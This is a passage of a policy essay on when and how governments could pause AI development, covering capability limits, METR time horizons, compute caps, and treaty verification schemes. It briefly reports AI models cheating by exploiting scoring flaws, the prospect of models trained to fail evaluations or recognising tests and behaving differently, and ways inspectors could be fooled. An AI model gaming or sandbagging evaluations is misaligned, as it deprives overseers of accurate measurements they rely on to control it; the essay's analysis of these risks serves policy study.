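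The best evidence that governments can move faster comes from June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend public access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at short notice, according to the weekly news round-up *The Sovereignty Wall & Vibe Coding's Reckoning* (2026). Several people in the discussion took this as a sign that a frightened government could halt AI at home very quickly. One thought that ordering the big American laboratories to stop would achieve about 80% of a proper pause, and that the details could be worked out later.

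The directive shows that Washington can quickly stop a company from selling a model. But it stopped only public access, not the training of stronger models, and it did not apply to China. An emergency order also depends on an emergency occurring while people can still respond.

If a treaty takes as long as Manheim suggested, people who want to stop now and people who would wait for expert level may disagree less than they seem to. Talks that began today and lasted four years would end in late 2030, and the AI Futures Project thinks developers could reach expert level in about 2030. Dickens concedes that by the time a pause is politically possible, "as soon as possible" may mean at human level. People who would wait still have to start preparing now, though they would set a higher capability limit in the treaty.

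### Money and jobs

Dickens doubts that anyone would stop at human level, which he defines as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. This is a lower standard than expert level, but he thinks such AI would already be so profitable that companies would lobby fiercely to keep improving it. He also distrusts the idea that a careful company should stay ahead and use its lead to work on safety at the last moment. Stopping then would certainly lose the company money, and a rival might still cause a disaster. Since disaster would be only a possibility if it continued, he expects the company to persuade itself that the risk was acceptable.

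The profit argument is weaker than it appears, because companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause and would give up only the extra income from better ones. A pause at human level would leave them with a far more valuable product than a pause today. But the expected extra income from the next model would probably be larger too, and companies would have more money for lobbying.

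Dickens argues that inspectors will find hidden research harder to catch if one person in a garage with the latest model can do work that once took a team of PhDs. That person would still need compute, most of which is in large data centres, so the danger is greatest for research that needs little compute. Dickens also warns that AI of this kind might change society so much that a plan made beforehand no longer works.

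He acknowledges, though, that the public already dislikes AI, and that if it starts taking people's jobs, their anger might create enough political will to outweigh the money. The job losses could be enormous. In Plan A's scenario, Rodriguez and Cox note, few Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Shulman likewise expects much more momentum for action once there is clear evidence that AI has become extremely capable. There are early signs that he is right. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI.

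It is less clear that anger about jobs would lead to this kind of pause. A pause at expert level would not give anyone their job back, because the existing AIs would keep working. Voters might prefer a tax on AI, a dividend or a ban on using it in their own profession. Stopping sooner would save more jobs, but there would be less anger to motivate a pause before the losses arrive.

### The assumptions that decide it

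Whether to stop now or wait depends mainly on how long it takes to stop, how much safety would benefit from stronger models, and whether political will rises or falls as AI becomes more capable. The time needed to stop could decide the question alone. If governments need longer to arrange a halt than AI takes to go from visibly dangerous to uncontrollable, waiting will lead to no pause, however much the later models would have helped with safety.

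If there is enough time, the choice depends on the other two assumptions: how useful a late pause would be, and how likely governments are to manage one. Suppose, for illustration, that they are only a fifth as likely to manage a late pause as an early one. Waiting is then the better bet if a late pause would be ten times as useful, as Davidson guesses, but not if it would be only twice as useful.

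An early pause could also change the chance of a later one, which this comparison leaves out by treating the two as alternatives. Suppose an early pause is worth one unit and a late one ten. Making the late pause ten percentage points more likely would add one unit and double the early pause's value, while making it ten points less likely would cancel that value. So anyone who shares Davidson's estimate has more reason to worry about whether governments would be willing to pause again than about how much researchers could learn from today's models.

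## Setting the limit and telling when AI has reached it

Whenever a pause begins, inspectors will need a capability limit they can apply to a particular model. "As good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks" is too vague. When the AI Futures Project used almost the same words on its blog to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a reader objected that it had not defined "virtually all". A model that beats experts at 95% of tasks could count as over or under the limit, depending on who chose the tasks.

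### Why there is no single human level

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that "human level" is not a point on a scale. People differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of mental work. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and skills that go together in people may not go together in AI. An AI that matched top experts at everything would therefore resemble no single person, and Aguirre compares it to a large group of experts combined.

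AI already shows the unevenness that Alexander expects of it at expert level. In *AI #196* (November 2026), thezvi reported that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He also called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. The gaps are wide even within one profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

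The limit's effect depends heavily on which skills are used to set it. If it applied as soon as AI beat experts at a single skill, it would have banned chess computers. If it applied only once AI matched experts at every skill, an AI that was still poor at interpreting images might already do all of AI research, and an intelligence explosion could start before the limit was reached.

### Test scores and task length

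The METR measure that Kokotajlo relies on is called the 50% time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve on which the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

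$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. A treaty could forbid any model with a horizon above, say, 160 hours, which is four 40-hour weeks of work.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 managed tasks of about four minutes in 2023, GPT-5 about three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve hours in February 2026. METR later estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

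METR can only measure a model's horizon if it has enough tasks that the model fails. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they would take a person. In January 2026 she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

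Some models make the measurement even less reliable by cheating, exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours under another treatment. The same model could therefore be far below or far above a 160-hour limit, depending on how cheating is scored.

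High scores help to sell models today, but under a limit developers would also want to cheat to get low scores, which would keep their models legal. A company could submit a model with poor tools or little time to think, or train it to fail the longest tasks. The model might also recognise the test and behave differently.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest evaluations of public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". To catch up, METR has added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models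 also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Harder tests may not last long either. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. If governments wrote such a test into a treaty, they would probably have to replace it before they had all ratified the treaty.

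### What a time horizon leaves out

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes METR's original tasks as unrealistic. A computer scores them, none involves working with or against other agents, and mistakes rarely have consequences. METR itself has acknowledged these differences. Lee adds that it is often unclear at work what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

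In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that records from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than METR's tests do, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support him on the first point. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. As a rough illustration, if we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and draw METR's curve through them, the horizon is a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, but the October horizon is still far short of 16 hours.

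These figures also have problems. OpenAI warned that its staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve, which would change the success rate even if nothing else changed. Under a limit, the developer would also be supplying evidence that could be used to restrict it.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* that a test can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, since a small step in score may be a huge step in ability or almost none. Fithian (2026) found a similar problem in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take them thirty. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are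 tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length.

Lewis's objection is a small problem for the limit itself, which only requires knowing whether a model scores above or below a line. It is a bigger problem for estimating how far below the line a model is, and governments need that estimate to stop in time.

### The share of research that AI does

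If the main fear is an intelligence explosion, governments could limit the share of AI research that AI does. Anthropic, which publishes a measure of this kind, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate.

AI's measured share of research depends on what the developer counts. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that in October, OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. If each researcher also worked eight hours, the agents did about 85% of the total hours. But OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind its newest models, so AI's share by that count was small.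 A company near the limit could choose whichever count suited it, or name a person as the leader of work that AI had done.

Governments could avoid the question of credit by measuring how much faster research has become. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with great uncertainty. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight because individual productivity is not the same as company-wide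 progress.

METR had better access than most inspectors could expect today, and it still had trouble making its case in public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help other developers. METR also warned that the index it relied on measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is hard to see without data on models Anthropic has not released. A limit that covered only public models would miss the most capable ones.

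Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. thezvi quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed it, based on her reading of METR's report. An outsider had to work this out from a redacted report, which is a poor sign for limits that developers apply to themselves.

The share of research done by AI also stops being informative at 100%, because it can't rise further as the AI improves. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a newer measure without this ceiling, METR's expenditure horizon. METR compares what an AI and a person must each spend to achieve the same improvement. The horizon is the budget at which they do equally well, with AI better value below it and people better value above it. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed,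 and the six models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. This measure is close to what a limit on AI research ought to use, but so far it covers only one contest, and the estimate of human costs is very uncertain.

### Training compute

Compute is the easiest quantity to count. Aguirre estimated that training a leading model in early 2025 took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. He wants hard legal caps on the compute used to train a model and to run it, backed by security features in the chips. He thinks the caps are enforceable because only a handful of companies make these chips.

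But the amount of compute needed for a given level of capability keeps changing. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought, while a later model of similar quality needed as little as a tenth of that. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed to train an equally good model to a third each year. After five years, a fixed cap would allow a model that would originally have needed 243 times as much compute as the cap. So the cap has to keep falling, and someone has to decide how fast.

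When METR investigated Anthropic, it was confident that the company's faster progress did not come from faster growth in training compute, so inspectors who watched only compute would have seen nothing unusual. Developers could also exploit the counting rules. A chip can do ten or more times as many operations at lower precision, so Aguirre would convert all counts to a standard precision. Companies might also split one training run into several, or train a small model on the output of a large one using little compute.

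Inspectors can still apply a cap before the model exists, which is a great advantage over a test. A cap therefore works better as a rule for which training runs need permission than as a definition of expert level.

OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But OpenAI measures it after pretraining, the first stage of training, so it misses much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, which has come from a later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success.

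Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments could also require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. This would slow AI's progress towards the limit but wouldn't set the limit.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre would define the dangerous kind of AI by a combination of three traits: autonomy, the ability to act without supervision; generality, the range of things a system can do and learn; and intelligence, by which he means competence at mental work. A chess program has superhuman intelligence in his sense but almost no generality, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but not very autonomous. He wants developers to be strictly liable for harm from systems that are strong in all three traits, and to face lighter rules for the safer systems that leave one out, which he calls "Tool AI".

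This definition would still apply when a test became outdated. It would also permit a superhuman program for designing medicines, which a ban on all AI that outperforms experts would prohibit.

Aguirre sets a lower limit than Plan A does. His "full" AGI can do essentially all human cognitive tasks without help, at or above the level of top experts. Plan A would allow companies to run millions of copies of roughly this kind of AI. Aguirre wants nobody to build it until people have the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely.

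But the traits are all matters of degree, so governments would still need tests to decide how much autonomy is too much. Autonomy is also easy to add later. In 2025 Aguirre gave a 90% chance that AI would reach human-level agency by combining existing models with known techniques, and a 5% chance that it would do so through larger models alone. A company could sell a system as a tool and leave its customers to write the short program that makes it an agent.

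Plan A relies less on a formula. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes its central rule, which lets each side see all of the other's AI research. If one side dislikes something, the two talk and "perhaps agree to ban it". Without a number in the treaty, developers have no numerical threshold to game. But two rival governments would have to keep agreeing about particular models while a lot of money depended on their decisions.

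### Stopping distance

Suppose that governments do settle on a number. AI will keep improving between the moment they decide to stop and the moment everyone has stopped, so the trigger has to be lower than the limit:

$$\text{trigger} = \frac{\text{limit}}{2^{\,\text{time to halt}/\text{doubling time}}}$$

If the limit is 160 hours on METR's measure and horizons double every four months, a halt that takes a year allows three more doublings, or eightfold growth. The trigger for ordering the halt must therefore be 20 hours for the best model. In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate horizons double just over four times in a year, and the trigger is close to 9 hours. The table gives the trigger for other assumptions, including METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time.

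| Time to halt | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 145 hours | 135 hours | 126 hours |
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours | 39 hours |
| 1 year | 49 hours | 20 hours | 9 hours |
| 2 years | 15 hours | 2.5 hours | 30 minutes |

The doubling time keeps changing. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth would put the one-year trigger at 16 hours, the point where METR's measurements became unreliable. If AI speeds up research during the halt, all the triggers in the table are too high.

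If a halt would take a year, AI has probably already passed the trigger for a 160-hour limit. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 passed 9 hours in February 2026, and Mythos Preview may have passed 20 hours soon afterwards. Raising the limit would make the trigger harder to detect, though 160 hours may be too low for expert level, since experts run projects that last years. For a limit of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the one-year triggers are 250 hours and about 117 hours. To calibrate a test at 250 hours, METR would have to pay people to spend more than six weeks on each task.

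Software tasks are also only part of expert work. METR's newest tests suggest that a model with a 160-hour software horizon might still be poor at judging which research is worth doing. A software horizon is therefore a bad definition of expert level, but it is a more reasonable trigger for a pause, because an intelligence explosion would start with AI research, much of which is software work.

The time needed to halt matters more than anything else in the table, and it is also the easiest factor for governments to change. Halting would probably take more than two years if governments began negotiating only once the trigger was reached. With a treaty and inspectors already in place, it might take only a month, so governments could let AI get much closer to the limit.

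### How far below the limit to stop

A shorter halt still needs a margin, because the measurement may be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's timings were off by as much as individual people differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 20 hours could really be 9 or 46.

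A finished model can also become more capable without further training. Aguirre describes how developers let a model search the web and run programs, or how they write software, known as scaffolding, that lets several copies work together. One copy might propose solutions while another checks them. He points out that a model must get each step right about 97% of the time to complete a 20-step task half the time. If a second copy caught half of the mistakes, the pair could complete a 40-step task with the same odds. Without the second copy, that doubling would take about four months of progress on METR's trend.

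More computation at run time can have the same effect, since it lets a model think for longer or try many approaches. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 would need about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to work through a set of visual puzzles as fast as a person. That is at least 10,000 times what he thinks a model needs to produce text at human speed. The result of a test therefore depends partly on the test's budget. The median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth use at least $23,000 worth. An inspector with a smaller budget could easily underestimate what the agents can do.

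This is a particular problem for a pause, because engineers could spend years improving the tools around a model after its training had stopped. Governments could apply the limit to the whole system, including its tools and computing budget, and test it again every few months. Aguirre's cap on running compute would help too. Governments would also need to be able to withdraw or restrict a model that had crossed the limit, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. Plan A advises against making the most advanced models downloadable, mainly because covert projects could use them and anyone could remove their safeguards.

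These allowances multiply. Suppose the allowance is a factor of 8 for progress during a one-year halt, 2.3 for measurement error and 2 for better tools. The trigger for a 160-hour limit is then a little over 4 hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached about 5 by January 2026. With a one-month halt, the trigger rises to about 29 hours. Both figures assume all three allowances are needed in full, so a sensible margin would probably be smaller. A wide margin also gives up some of the help with safety research that was the reason for waiting. But if the step to superintelligence is as short as on Plan A's default trajectory, governments that set the margin too narrow might not have time to correct it.

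## Getting developers and states to keep to the limit

One company can adopt a capability limit alone, the leading companies can adopt it together, or governments can impose it by treaty. A pause that covers more developers is harder to arrange but can last longer, because fewer rivals are left outside it to catch up.

### One company alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

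A company that pauses alone can do so only for as long as its lead over its rivals lasts, so a company that is level with them gains almost nothing by stopping. Its rivals carry on, and a careful developer loses whatever influence it had at the frontier of AI development.

But the old pledge was useful regardless of how long a pause would last, because outsiders knew in advance what should make the company stop. The new condition will be much harder for them to check, since Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is and whether the lead is significant. The condition also gives a careful company a reason to race for a lead it may never use, which is the strategy Dickens distrusts.

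### The companies together

If all the leading American companies stopped at once, none would fall behind the others. How long they could pause would then depend on their lead over China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. They think even a pause by both countries would last only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

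In 2026 the heads of several companies began to publicly support a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic had already said that it wanted the world to be able to slow or halt work on the most advanced AI. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for anyone else.

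According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

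Embedded evaluators would make a later agreement easier to check, but they do not slow anyone down. Amodei's second step could amount to a pause, but it needs nearly every frontier company to take part, so Zuckerberg's doubts matter more than Musk's approval. Companies that agree to hold back their products may also break American antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission.

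A law would bind Meta too, and nobody would have to trust a competitor's promise. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). But an American law would not cover China, so the pause would still last only about as long as the American lead.

### Plan A's treaty, step by step

Plan A is designed for two governments that each expect the other to cheat. The procedure, as Alexander describes it on Astral Codex Ten, has five main steps.

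1. **Declare the chips.** Each country states where its AI chips are and how many it has. Most are in data centres that use a power station's worth of electricity, which are hard to hide. Investigators trace the rest through the customer records of the companies that design and make chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.
2. **Control the new supply.** Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments tell the factories to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check.
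3. **Bring the chips into inspected data centres.** Each side's auditors may enter the other's sites and install monitoring equipment. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, also on Alexander's blog, adds that the data centres must be very secure against cyberattack and that chips would eventually carry software with which either country could halt them.
4. **Run existing models only.** This is the halt of 2029, during which the governments negotiate the permanent rules.
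5. **Resume training in the open.** Companies publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations stay private, and the companies do not release the finished models for download.

The early halt (step 4) needs much simpler checks than the later regime (step 5). During the halt, inspectors only have to tell whether chips are training a model or running one. In step 5, they have to understand what is being trained and whether it is about to cross the limit. The plan relies on publication for this, so that thousands of outside researchers can help the inspectors look for dangerous work.

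Each country regulates its own companies, with no world regulator in charge, and the other countries can see the results. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compared the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two had been more or less enemies and kept spying on each other, but their officials were in constant contact about the details of the war. He imagines hundreds of people in each government working together in a similar way, with other countries joining over the first year or two.

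Governments would need to stay in constant contact, because the treaty leaves many decisions open. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, in which AI keeps learning while it works. Researchers around the world notice at once, and an argument begins over whether to allow it. A critic objects that the plan gives governments no way to settle such a dispute short of destroying each other's newer data centres.

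The critic has found a gap. Diplomats could fill it with an arbitration panel, or with a rule that disputed research stops until both sides agree. But either government could abuse that rule to block any research the other was good at.

### The chips that inspectors miss

Even if inspectors find 98.5% of chips, a government could have put the other 1.5% into a secret military AI programme. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project estimates such a covert project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

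The main reason is that a covert project would have so little compute. In the scenario's side story about cheating, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half do AI research, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth of the compute used for research in the open. It would also have to stay hidden for the whole decade, while thousands of people knew about it and detection methods improved. The AI Futures Project thinks a project of that size would probably be found, though its members had different intuitions about covert projects and consider their estimate very uncertain.

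Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. If that is right, inspectors trying to find 98.5% of China's chips today would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled ones.

The Chinese government may know where smuggled chips are, though, and Kokotajlo thinks what matters is whether it does. Beijing could declare chips it knew about, but if it didn't know where they were, it couldn't prove that it was acting in good faith, and the talks might fail even though both sides wanted a deal. He would therefore either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

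The smuggled chips will also become a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 would be only about 0.3% of the 200 million chips in the scenario's 2029. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's stock. The share matters if a covert project has to win a race against open projects. But if some fixed amount of computing is enough to build a superintelligence nobody can control, a hidden project with enough chips is dangerous even if everyone else has a thousand times more.

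The ten-year estimate also assumes that the covert project has to do most of the work itself, but during a pause at expert level it could steal an expert-level model. On Plan A's default trajectory, the next step, to superintelligence, takes two months. A rough illustration assumes that this step takes all the research compute in the comparison above and that the covert project has one two-hundredth of it. The project would then need 33 years if the speed of progress is proportional to compute, but only 28 months if it grows with the square root of compute. Nobody knows which assumption is closer. Because one successful theft could make the ten-year margin much shorter, a pause at expert level depends about as much on guarding the models as on counting the chips.

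### MIRI's stricter agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025, after Kokotajlo and Larsen commented on it. It starts from the same two countries and search for chips as Plan A, but would stop AI much sooner and control it more tightly.

The agreement's central rules limit how many operations a developer may use to train a model. Nobody may use more than 10²⁴. A developer needs approval to use between 10²² and 10²⁴, and inspectors monitor the training. Anyone may train freely below 10²². The upper threshold is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would forbid anyone to train it again in the same way, though people could go on using it.

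To stop developers from training in secret, the agreement also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years, so someone with a permitted cluster could break the rules only very slowly. At the same speed per chip, a developer using all 660,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate together would reach the upper threshold in about 25 minutes.

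| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI stops | At expert level, after several years of controlled progress | Near or below the level of late 2025 |
| Training | Allowed below a ceiling that both countries raise together | Forbidden above 10²⁴ operations and monitored above 10²² |
| Research on better algorithms | Published, so that everyone can see it | Forbidden if it leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
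| New data centres | Encouraged, in inspected sites | Allowed, in inspected sites |
| Intended length | About ten years until superintelligence | As long as necessary, possibly decades |

Enforcement would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. If a country continued anyway, the members would use diplomacy and then sanctions. If those failed, they could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means, which might include force, judging by the comparison with past interventions against weapons programmes. The United States and China would sit on an executive council that could change the thresholds.

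A ban on research is unusual, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it, but they include it because fixed thresholds weaken as algorithms improve. At the historical rate of improvement, about threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations to train today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with sixteen permitted chips could then train it in a week without telling anybody. A single discovery can also make the thresholds obsolete at once. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

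Proponents think a ban on AI research is enforceable because few people can do the forbidden work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods during permitted training runs, which would show that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

The draft has an important limitation for a pause at expert level, because Scher and colleagues designed it mainly to prevent training, in a world where the most dangerous models do not exist yet. They warn that once a model can do much of AI research by itself, governments must also control how people run it, which would require more intrusive inspections. A pause at expert level starts in that situation, so its inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was using a permitted model on permitted chips to design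 a forbidden model.

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, thinks well of Plan A as a vision. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he doubts that it would work as written, because people and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks it might still produce evidence that convinces leaders to shut down AI development.

### Checking what a chip is doing

Both proposals need a way to tell what a rival's data centre is doing. Inspectors could in principle distinguish training a model from running one, because the largest training runs involve thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, whereas a much smaller group can run a finished model. Inspectors could fit devices that limit the traffic between groups of chips. Companies could then serve customers, but training a large model would be very slow.

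This has become less reliable as training has changed. Much of the computing in the later, reward-based stage consists of running the model. Inspectors would then also need to look at the work itself. They could record what goes in and comes out of the chips, choose some jobs at random, and repeat them on trusted equipment to see if the results match. If a fraction *f* of the jobs is secret training and the inspectors repeat *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

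$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If one job in a thousand is secret, inspectors who repeat 5,000 jobs have a more than 99% chance of catching the cheat, so they need to repeat only a tiny part of a data centre's work. But this calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict which jobs the inspectors will choose, and that the inspectors recognise every false record they see. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance falls to about 39%. Inspectors may well miss some false records, because the same model on the same chips does not always produce exactly the same output, and a careful cheat could pass off a false record as normal variation. Someone might also have tampered with the monitoring chips before the inspectors received them.

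Alexander says that equipment good enough for Plan A is one or two years away. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. These sums are small compared with what companies spend on data centres. It is less certain whether the equipment would withstand a government that owned the building and had years to attack it. Nobody has yet used it to police an agreement between rivals. According to the unofficial *Executive summary* of Plan A, late equipment would make the plan riskier, slower and more expensive, but its creators would still go ahead.

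In the meantime, governments could use human inspectors. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and they doubt that any remote method would work on chips whose location is unknown. A halt on all training would be the easiest rule for inspectors to police, since they could disconnect the cables. The moving ceiling that follows in Plan A is much harder to police, so the equipment matters most as AI approaches expert level.

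### Publishing research or restricting it

Better algorithms help hidden projects. In response, Plan A would make companies publish their training research, while MIRI would forbid much of that research.

When the AI Futures Project announced its plan, one reader argued for restricting the publication of AI research. He said that limits on large data centres would not save anyone if researchers published an algorithm that gave modest computers superhuman ability. He pointed out that the transformer spread because Google published it, and that the American government has restricted publication on military radar since the Second World War. He proposed allowing only researchers with a security clearance to see advanced work, and placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

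A second reader asked what would happen if those laboratories found the algorithm. Both governments would know it, and either could run it secretly on a few chips with nobody outside watching. The first reader agreed that this would be very bad, but he wanted secrecy mainly to delay the discovery. Kokotajlo's group gave another reason for openness: the public and other scientists cannot judge whether AI is safe if researchers are forbidden to discuss it. The group was willing to consider tighter rules, given enough political support and a way to reduce the harm.

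Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress by making most AI progress come from larger training runs. This is a sensible compromise during the rise to expert level, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. But it leaves the world with far more chips when the pause begins, and any algorithmic discovery published after that can be tried on all of them.

How much this matters depends partly on whether new algorithms help small projects. Another reader in the same discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is roughly right, published research would mostly help the large, inspected data centres, and the four-year calculation about MIRI's thresholds is too pessimistic. But the remaining 10% could include what the critics fear, a new kind of AI that hardly needs data centres. A ban would make that discovery less likely and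 openness would let more people notice it, but neither proposal deals well with the risk.

The best policy on openness may therefore change when AI reaches the limit. Before then, openness helps inspectors see how close each developer is. Afterwards, the parties no longer want anyone to make AI more capable, so they lose less by restricting capability research. They could go on publishing alignment research and inspection results. But methods for making models more controllable often make them more useful as well, so somebody would have to decide which papers to hold back.

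### What each side would get

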